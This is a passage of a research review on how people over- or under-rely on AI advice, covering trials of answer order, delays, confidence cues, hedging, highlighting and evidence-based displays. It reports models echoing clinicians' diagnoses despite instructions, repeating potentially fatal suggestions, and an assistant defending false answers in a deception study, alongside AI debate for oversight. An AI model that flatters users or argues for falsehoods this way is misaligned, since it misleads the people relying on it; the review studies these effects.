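Language models add a new complication, because people often give the model their own answer along with the case. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 doctors who diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. In one group, the doctor read the model's analysis before answering. In the other, the doctor answered first and then pasted the case and their answer into the chat. The model could also summarize where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

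Doctors without AI scored 75% on a rubric covering diagnoses, evidence and next steps. Doctors who answered first reached 82% after seeing the model's analysis, and those who saw it before answering scored 85%. The 3-point difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

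This result favours showing the AI first, but it is weak evidence about overreliance. The model alone averaged 87%, so following it more closely would tend to raise scores, as in the early experiments on explanations. The researchers planted no errors and did not report how often doctors accepted wrong advice. The groups also differed in more than the order, because doctors who answered first saw the summary of disagreements automatically, while the others could choose whether to see it.

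These doctors did change their minds after seeing the model's analysis. Among those who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Doctors who judge first therefore don't always stick to their answers as the radiologists did. A summary of disagreements may make revision easier, and a doctor can add a diagnosis to a list without admitting that the first one was wrong.

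The order also influenced the model, even though it had instructions to disregard the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the model went first.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's reasoning changes AI diagnoses, using simulations with 61 published medical cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model analysed a case alone and then again after seeing a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning included the right diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly because they could copy it. When the reasoning left it out, they listed it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o had the largest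 drop, at 29.8 points, and repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that experts had rated as potentially fatal. Gemini 3 Pro showed no significant drop. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way and kept the benefit of good input.

An AI that copies the doctor can make a wrong first answer look confirmed. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis is right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1). An independent AI gives the same diagnosis in 80% of the cases where the doctor is right and 20% of the cases where the doctor is wrong. If the two agree, the odds that the diagnosis is right rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. If the AI has instead seen the doctor's answer, and agrees in 90% of the cases where the doctor is right and 60% of the cases where the doctor is wrong, agreement raises the odds only to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. A doctor who assumes the AI's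 opinion is independent will then be too confident.

The obvious remedy is to have the model analyse the case before it receives the person's answer, and to hide the result until the person has answered too. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) recommends recording both judgments separately in this way, but notes that the idea is untested. The veterinary radiologists' answers couldn't influence their AI, because it received only the X-ray.

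### What a delay might do

A delay gives people a chance to form a view without requiring them to record it. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* that the usual goal of making software as fast as possible may be wrong for software that helps with important decisions. Park's (2020) master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, describes online and in-person experiments in which people did simple visual recognition tasks with a faster or slower algorithm. Participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when the algorithms were slower, so the delay made them more selective and not just more sceptical. In interviews, they said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare the algorithm's process with their own.

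But a delay can also change what people think of the algorithm. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) found, in seven studies with 1,928 participants, that people judged slow algorithmic predictions less accurate and were less willing to rely on them, while they judged slow human predictions more accurate. People took slowness as a sign of effort, but they didn't take an algorithm's effort as a sign of quality. Attitudes may be different now that many chat systems visibly reason before they answer. Users who expect longer reasoning to produce better answers might trust a slow chatbot more, and a delay could then increase overreliance.

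A wait could therefore affect reliance in at least three ways: by giving people time to form a view, by making the AI seem to be working hard, or by annoying them. In the meal experiment, a message said that the AI was processing the image during the 30-second wait, so the wait could have had all three effects.

An experiment could separate these effects by varying whether people can see the case during the wait and what they are told caused the delay. If the benefit comes from forming a view, it should disappear when the case stays hidden until the advice arrives. If it comes from apparent effort, it should remain when the case is hidden but disappear when people are told that a slow connection caused the delay. If the delay annoys people, they should report more frustration, probably increasingly so as the waits accumulate. Neither apparent effort nor annoyance gives people new information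 about the case, so each should change acceptance of right and wrong advice by similar amounts. Park's results best fit the explanation that people form a view during the wait, since people followed good and bad algorithms differently.

### Giving more time to uncertain cases

Rastogi and colleagues studied a different kind of delay, in which people see the AI's answer immediately but can't move on until a set time has passed. This gives them time to check the answer, but not to form their own view before seeing it.

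In their first experiment, 47 crowd workers predicted whether students would pass a class. They practised on 15 students with known results and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. For eight of these students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Overreliance, the share of these reversed predictions that participants accepted, was 52% when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25.

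On the other 28 predictions, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The accuracy figures in the paper imply that seven of these predictions were wrong. Even if every disagreement had been about one of those seven, people would still have accepted about 60% of the AI's genuine errors. More time helped people reject answers that conflicted with what they had learned, but it didn't help them spot errors they lacked the knowledge to recognize. The time limits were maximums, so the results could equally mean that rushing people increases overreliance or that slowing them down reduces it.

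Time is limited, so Rastogi and colleagues proposed spending more of it on cases where the AI is unsure. This is a form of selective friction, which means slowing people down only where it seems likely to help. The time for each kind of case has to fit the average available:

(share of low-confidence cases × time for each) + (share of high-confidence cases × time for each) = average time per case

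If half the cases are low-confidence and half are high-confidence, people could have 25 seconds for each low-confidence case and 10 for each high-confidence one, an average of 17.5 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues prove that giving high-confidence cases the minimum time is the best policy if extra time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones.

They tested the policy on 479 people, using the same task but hiding from the AI some of the information about the students that the participants could see. The table shows accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong and unsure.

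| Group | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds per case | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 36.4% |
| AI, time assigned at random | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 37.5% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure, with its confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 43.8% |

Extra time on its own made almost no difference. It helped when people also saw why they were getting it, but they recovered only about 7 of the 25 points they had lost because of the wrong advice. No group saw the confidence labels without the changes in timing, so the labels alone may have produced the benefit.

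Overall accuracy was about the same in all groups, between 61% and 62%. People who got extra time without being told why also agreed less with the AI when it was confident. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the long pauses, which came only on the AI's weakest cases, made the AI look worse than it was.

The policy also gave people the least time to catch the AI's high-confidence errors. The AI was wrong on 30% of its high-confidence cases, which works out to 6 of its 16 errors.

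### Choosing the order case by case

Deciding when to slow people down requires an estimate of how likely the person is to be right, as well as the AI's confidence. If the AI is 60% likely to be right and the person 50%, encouraging the person to doubt the AI will probably make the decision worse. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, therefore estimated both probabilities for each case.

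Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant first judged a few examples. Software inferred decision rules from these judgments, and the participant corrected any that didn't match their thinking. For each new case, the system estimated how likely the participant was to be right by applying the rules to similar cases with known answers and calculating the success rate, with closer matches counting more.

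One version of the system used these estimates to choose the order. It showed people the AI's recommendation immediately when the AI was more likely to be right, so that anchoring would pull them towards it, and made them answer first when they were more likely to be right. A second version displayed the estimates, and a third adapted the recommendation. In an experiment with 293 people, all three led to more appropriate reliance than designs based on the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. They also improved accuracy. People's ratings of the experience were mostly similar across the designs.

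This addresses the main weakness of always having people answer first, which is that they also stick to their own answers when the AI is right. But the estimates require past cases with known answers that resemble the new case. If an AI fails in a way those cases don't cover, the system may overestimate the AI's accuracy and show its wrong answer first. People who often see the AI's answer first will also get less practice at judging cases alone, and the estimates of their ability could become outdated.

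### Costs, loopholes and suitable tasks

Answering first adds the time the unaided judgment takes, minus whatever time people would have spent on the case anyway. For the veterinary radiologists, who had to study the X-ray in either order, the added time was too small to measure. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they didn't, but the difference was not significant. Without the six doctors who did not always follow the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was significant. A delay adds a fixed amount of time that designers can choose, but it can be long relative to a quick task. Rastogi and colleagues' longest time limit was two and a half times their shortest.

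People can get around either measure. Some of those six doctors pasted in the case without their own answer, even though a researcher was available throughout the session. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, every finding was set to "no" with a likelihood of 0% by default, and radiologists left about three-quarters of the likelihoods at 0%. Most of the findings were absent, but nobody can tell how many of these answers were judgments rather than untouched defaults. A form that starts blank would at least require radiologists to enter each answer.

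A delay is even easier to get around than a required first answer. In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, only 15 of the 47 participants said they frequently used all the time they had. A delay also leaves no record of whether anyone thought about the case, whereas first answers leave one that an employer can check against the correct answers once these are known. If a reviewer's first answers are little better than guesses, the reviewer is either entering placeholders or can't judge these cases alone. The record also shows how often the reviewer abandons right answers and sticks with wrong ones.

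Answering first suits tasks where a competent person can reach a short, definite answer without the AI, such as a diagnosis or a risk rating, and where the AI's answer doesn't depend on theirs. It makes less sense when people use the AI because they couldn't do the task themselves. A short delay is better suited to judgments people can make by looking, as in Park's visual tasks. It won't help much if people have to read a long file or do a calculation to form a view, unless the delay gives them enough time to do that. If the AI already takes a while to respond, showing people the case while they wait adds no further delay.

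## Showing how uncertain the AI is

A required first answer or a delay takes time on every case, including the many where the AI is right. An uncertainty display should direct people's effort to the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Designers have tried several forms:

- A numerical confidence gives one figure for the whole answer, as in the baseline group of Bansal and colleagues' experiment.
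- Probabilities for all the options also show how close the runner-up came. Some of Cohen and colleagues' students saw these with the visual puzzles.
- Hedged wording expresses doubt in the answer itself, for example with "I'm not sure, but".
- Highlighting marks particular words, figures or steps as doubtful.
- A disclaimer warns that the AI can make mistakes. It is usually the same on every answer, so it may make people more careful in general but can't tell them which answers to check.

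### When a cue can help

Showing an AI's confidence helps people find errors only if the confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones and people act on the difference. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that difference. An AI that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

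Researchers therefore use two measures. Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. An AI that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0 but an AUC of 0.5.

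Suppose an AI gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a low-confidence flag appears on 6 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 6 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 81 | 4 | 4.7% |
| All answers | 90 | 10 | 10% |

A reviewer who checks only the flagged answers has 15 to check instead of 100. The 4 remaining errors now look safe.

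Flags can raise or lower the number of errors a reviewer corrects, depending on what the reviewer does with the flagged and unflagged answers. Suppose that without flags, the reviewer skims all 100 answers and corrects 3 of the 10 errors. With flags, they study the 15 flagged answers, which contain 6 of the errors, and accept the rest. If they correct 5 of those 6, the flags have helped. If the flagged cases are so hard that they correct only 2, they do worse than without flags, even though the flags were informative.

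### How well confidence separates right from wrong answers

The flag in this example has an AUC of 0.75, which is typical of language models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, across different models and ways of measuring confidence. In an example it gives, a model has to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. If a person checked the withheld answers instead, they would have to check more than 60 in every 100. The studies it cites for the AUC range date from 2024 and 2025, so the newest models may do better.

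Calibration is harder to assess in AI agents because they repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, verify a result or ask for help. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual measures, which come from classification tasks, miss many of agents' calibration failures.

Readers can't necessarily infer a model's internal confidence from its text, even when that confidence is informative. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read a model's answers and explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. Participants did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs.

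| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong.

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". They judged answers more likely to be correct when the wording was more confident. Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model that words its answers according to its confidence. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished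 right answers from wrong ones. People who used such a model regularly might react differently.

### When people can't improve on the AI

Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help people answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They could better tell which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know the right ones. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions.

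An earlier experiment with numerical confidence had the same problem. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 crowd workers predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, answering alone before deciding whether to use the AI's prediction. Half the workers also saw a statement that the AI was right "N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence between 50% and 100%. The AI was right on 75% of these cases, and people alone on 65%.

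People who saw the AI's confidence scores switched to its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them switched about equally often at every level. But the scores did not significantly improve accuracy. People had usually already reached the same answer as the AI when the AI's confidence was high. When it was low, relying on their own judgment didn't help because they were still less accurate than the AI.

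Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by training a version of it without data on marital status, which participants could see. This made no significant difference to how often participants switched to the AI's prediction. A low confidence score is most useful to someone who can look for more evidence.

### Hedged wording

Small changes in wording can have large effects on reliance. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I would answer it's" and 92% when it began "I'm completely sure it's".

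*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of adding hedges to answers from a real AI system. The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which were right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, the researchers added hedges to half of the answers, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but") and in impersonal form for the other ("It's not clear, but"). They chose these answers at random, so the hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was right.

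People who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect (67.9%), which was not significant. People without AI did best, at 74.2%. An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right and wrong answers:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
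|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Random hedges can improve accuracy here because the AI was wrong half the time and people could look up the answer. With a more accurate AI, the same hedges would probably make people's answers less accurate. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the other rates stayed the same, an impersonal hedge would change accuracy by 0.9 × (−11.7) + 0.1 × 15.2, a loss of about 9 percentage points. A first-person hedge would lower it by about 2 points. With an accurate AI, hedges are useful only if they appear mostly on wrong answers.

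First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future (2.91 compared with 3.25 on a five-point scale), so a company that wants people to keep using its product may have a reason to avoid such hedges.

### Highlighted passages

Highlighting can show which part of a long answer is doubtful, which a single score can't. It worked well in an experiment where people could easily check the highlighted figures.

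Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked people which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length. In their first experiment, people with a search tool built on a language model took about half as long as people with an ordinary search engine and were about as accurate on four routine comparisons. On a fifth, the tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, and only 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search. The two groups still rated their tools about equally reliable.

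In a second experiment, 120 people used a similar language-model tool. One group saw figures in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw the more probable figures in green, and a third saw no highlighting. On the comparison where the tool tended to be wrong, accuracy was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red only and 58% with both colours. Accuracy on the two routine comparisons was high in all three groups.

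The improvement came mostly from people asking the tool again. Among those whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question on the difficult comparison, compared with 2 of 19 without it. On the routine comparison just before, 5 of 24 with highlighting and 2 of 19 without it did so. Highlighting therefore increased checking much more when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

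Conditions were close to ideal, because Spatharioti and colleagues set up the tool so that its errors would have low confidence and follow-up queries would return correct figures. But more than 40% of the people who saw highlighting still chose the wrong car. The result for wrong advice also comes from a single comparison.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested uncertainty displays under less favourable conditions. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, of which four were wrong. People could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, scores for its separate arguments, or shading on individual words.

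| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading on words made people agree with the AI significantly more often overall. Scores for each argument made people check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these people checked less because they felt able to judge the answer from the display itself.

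Poor uncertainty scores may be part of the problem. The researchers wanted to test what current methods produce, so they did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Word-level probabilities are also easy to misread because they measure how predictable a word was. A model may split the probability between two synonyms, which lowers the score of both, and give a false name a high score. The car experiment highlighted only figures, for which uncertainty about the word is much closer to uncertainty about the fact. The three medical displays also estimated uncertainty in different ways, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences between them.

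### A disclaimer, highlighting and an implicit answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three changes to advice from GPT-4o. The first added a disclaimer reminding people to verify the information. The second highlighted improbable words in two shades of red. The third, an implicit answer, gave the argument or calculation but left out the conclusion, so people had to work it out. This is closer to a forcing function than to an uncertainty cue.

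The researchers asked each of 400 people to answer two hard LSAT questions and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered alone, saw the advice and answered again. They could earn a bonus of up to about 20% of their pay for accurate answers. On the LSAT questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. On the jars, it ranged from far too low to far too high.

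Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. They defined overreliance as following advice that would not improve that answer, and underreliance as not following advice that would improve it. For the jars, the table counts any movement towards the advice as following it. Asterisks mark significant differences from plain advice.

| Advice | LSAT: overreliance | LSAT: underreliance | Jars: overreliance | Jars: underreliance |
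|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| With highlighting | 38%* | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Implicit answer | 37%* | 42% | 57%* | 33%* |

On the LSAT questions, highlighting and implicit answers both significantly reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, though the increases were not significant. In the jar task, implicit answers reduced overreliance by 28 points and increased underreliance by 24. The jar results depend on what counts as following the advice. When Bo and colleagues counted people as following it only if they adopted the AI's estimate almost completely, the disclaimer significantly reduced overreliance, from 32% to 21%, and highlighting significantly increased underreliance, from 53% to 70%.

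None of the changes significantly affected accuracy on either task. Across all groups, accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. If people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, accuracy would have reached 62.1%. Estimates for the jars were off by 45.7% on average before the advice and 47.0% after it. Always choosing the better estimate would have reduced the error to 29.0%.

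The disclaimer looks best on the LSAT questions because both kinds of mistake became less common. Neither change was significant on its own, but the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of the rate of following good advice to the rate of following bad advice, from 1.17 to 1.62. This ratio can be misleading, since someone who follows 20% of good advice and 10% of bad advice has a ratio of 2 despite ignoring most of the good advice. The disclaimer group's rates don't have this problem, but the result comes from two questions and was not repeated with the jars.

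The disclaimer was identical on every answer, so any improvement must have come from people looking at the advice more carefully. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore the disclaimer over time. It took little extra time to read, whereas highlighting and implicit answers significantly slowed people down. People who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain advice did.

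### Errors the AI makes confidently

An uncertainty cue can't mark an error that the AI makes with high confidence. In the earlier example, 4 of the 10 errors have no flag. An unflagged answer has a 4.7% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for an answer from the same AI without flags. On the cost-benefit account, checking an unflagged answer is therefore worth less than half as much as it would be without flags. A reviewer who responds sensibly to the flags will examine unflagged answers less, and may be less likely to find the 4 errors among them.

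Kim and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect evidence that the absence of a hedge doesn't make people more likely to accept errors. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the impersonal group were right 32.8% of the time, almost the same as people whose AI never hedged (33.0%). In the first-person group, the figure was 43.6%, so first-person hedges may have made people more careful about every answer. But the hedges were random and each person saw only eight questions, so people had little opportunity to learn that answers without hedges were safer.

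If flags are usually right, people have good reason to trust unflagged answers, which might make them overlook the errors that the flags miss. To test this, researchers could give two groups the same large set of cases, one with flags and one without, and compare how often each group corrects those errors. The green figures in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment could have provided a stricter test, because they explicitly mark an answer as reliable, but the researchers designed the task so that the wrong figures would usually be red.

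## Showing alternatives, questions or subtasks instead of one answer

An uncertainty cue still accompanies a single answer, so when the AI is confidently wrong, users see no alternative. Some designers therefore show several answers, or none. The top-2 explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment and the implicit answers that Bo and colleagues tested were mild versions of this. Stronger versions give people evidence, questions or parts of the problem and let them draw their own conclusions.

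### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes evaluative AI, in which a person picks a hypothesis, the system shows the evidence for and against it, and the person can then try another. Miller explains the approach with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but hardly ever an opinion. Miller likens evaluative AI to Prudence and argues that most decision aids resemble Bluster, even with cognitive forcing, which only delays the advice.

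Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that lists seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

Miller expects this to work because it resembles how good decision-makers already think. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation with reasons is little help in finding such evidence, because the reasons usually all support the recommendation.

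Miller also warns that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence is more work than accepting an answer. Miller therefore recommends the approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, likewise warns that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

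Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled test. Their system calculated how strongly each feature of a case supported each hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log (chance of seeing the feature if the hypothesis is true / chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If 40% of expensive houses but only 10% of other houses are in a certain district, being in that district is evidence that a house is expensive. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) uses the same measure in a tool for images of skin cancer.

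The 302 online participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model's prediction was wrong for six of the houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence behind it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three price ranges, also without the prediction. For the last two groups, overreliance means choosing the same wrong answer as the hidden prediction.

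| What people saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for all three ranges, prediction hidden | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 minutes |

Hiding the model's prediction reduced overreliance by about 20 points, both for people who saw only the evidence behind the prediction and for people who saw the evidence for all three ranges. People who saw the prediction agreed with the model 8 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. This gap was 5 points for people who saw only the evidence behind the prediction and 22 points for those who saw the evidence for all three ranges. The last group also scored best on a measure that rewards confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones. The differences in time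 were not significant.

The third display still made people reject correct predictions more often. Even if everyone who avoided the model's error had then chosen the correct price, this display would do better than the first only if the model were correct less than about 76% of the time, assuming the other rates stayed the same.

The evidence shown in place of the model's prediction also came from that model, so someone who adds up the weights for each price range can work out what the model would have recommended. For one expensive house, the evidence clearly favoured a medium price, and in a follow-up experiment every participant with this display chose medium.

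### Arguments from a language model

Language models can write arguments for and against almost any option, which makes Miller's idea much easier to apply. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested the idea on reports of illegal social media posts. European Union law requires users to substantiate these reports. The researchers showed 450 people in Germany a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal. Participants had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post violated and explain their choice.

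A third of the participants had no AI. Another third saw one highlighted provision with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. Everyone with AI got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other.

| Advice | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| One provision with a rationale | 46.0% | 86.7% |
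| Arguments for and against | 74.0% | 82.0% |

The 28-point difference on wrong advice is large, and the 4.7-point loss on right advice was not statistically significant. If both differences are real, the arguments improve results overall as long as the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. They helped most when the AI wrongly favoured a provision close to the right one. When it favoured an irrelevant provision, people in both groups usually noticed.

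When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with arguments on both sides and 204 seconds with a single recommendation. People who saw the arguments did not write better explanations of their choice, so they may have used the arguments to choose without thinking more deeply about the case.

The arguments may not fully explain the result. Only one of the two displays highlighted an answer, and people often go along with a preselected option. Separating the two effects would have required a group that saw arguments on both sides and a highlighted provision.

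### Questions in place of explanations

A system can also turn its explanation into a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 210 people judge whether statements were logically valid. Some received no feedback, some received an AI's recommendation with an ordinary explanation, and some received a question.

Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives an example. The statement was that violent video games cause aggression, and the reason given was that one player stabbed another after losing a game. The question was whether one aggressive player means that everyone who plays such a game will be aggressive. People who received questions recognised flawed statements better than either of the other groups and were more inclined to look for further information.

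The question leaves the last step to the reader but points to the flaw, so a system can ask it only after finding the flaw itself. If the system has analyzed the argument incorrectly, its question will direct people to the wrong place, and a leading question about a sound argument could make them doubt it. The result is therefore good evidence that questions are an effective way to deliver a correct criticism, but weaker evidence that they protect people from an AI's mistakes.

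### Devil's advocates and second opinions

A devil's advocate argues against whatever the AI recommends, right or wrong, so only the content of its objection, not the fact that it objects, can help a person tell whether the recommendation is right. This may be why the devil's advocate in *Beyond Recommender* reduced overreliance but also increased underreliance.

A second opinion is different, because the second adviser may agree. Its usefulness depends on whether the two advisers make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 100 two-option cases. A second AI that is equally accurate but makes unrelated errors will contradict it in 16 of those 20 cases. If the second AI repeats 15 of the 20 errors, it will contradict the first in only 5 of them, and the other 15 will look confirmed. Two models trained on similar data may well be closer to this second scenario. The second AI will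 also contradict some of the first AI's 80 right answers, 16 if the errors are unrelated and 5 if 15 errors are shared.

### Whether true claims are easier to defend

All these designs face the same objection. A person who can't check two opposed arguments can only compare how convincing they sound, which helps only if the true side tends to sound more convincing. The arguments don't help if an AI can defend a false claim equally well, and they leave the person worse off if it defends the false claim better.

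AI debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, relies on the same assumption. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) list debate among the best-known approaches to overseeing AI systems more capable than their supervisors, but note that empirical tests remain limited.

Several findings suggest that false claims can be easy to defend. GPT-4's justifications persuaded some consultants to accept wrong answers, and the evidence about the expensive house misled everyone who saw it. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, people read conversations in which an assistant was either honest or defending a false answer, and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. They were right 73% of the time. Calling every conversation suspicious would have done almost as well, since 67 of the 100 were deceptive.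 However, the deceptive conversations were hard cases, because the researchers had picked ones that had changed the original user's mind or shaken their confidence.

The legal experiment is the best evidence on the other side. On the posts where the AI was wrong, Sekwenz and colleagues gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments and played down the competing ones. People still chose the right provision 74% of the time. But they could also compare the post with the provisions, so they may have chosen correctly because they checked, rather than because the right provision had the better argument.

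*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) supports that reading. Participants assessed an AI's verdicts on claims and could open the source documents in the same window. About two-thirds opened every document. With the documents available, participants could assess the AI's output successfully whichever explanation came with it. They relied less on the AI's advice when they used the documents, but this is only a correlation because they chose when to use them.

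Danry et al. (2025) propose another defence against AI-written misinformation: teaching people to recognise logically invalid arguments. This would help when the argument for a false claim is invalid, but not when it is valid and starts from a false premise, which people can discover only by checking the premise.

Showing arguments for and against an answer is therefore most promising when each argument points to something people can inspect. Even then, both sides may omit the same evidence. If the skin-lesion tool fails to detect a scar, neither the evidence for a diagnosis nor the evidence against it will include the scar, and the doctor will have to find it by examining the patient.

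### Two answers or a set of subtasks

Xu and colleagues studied whether people can improve on an AI that is already more accurate than they are. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and the detection of deception. They left one source out of the main analysis because the AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, made almost no mistakes on it. On the remaining test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of several people 49.9%.

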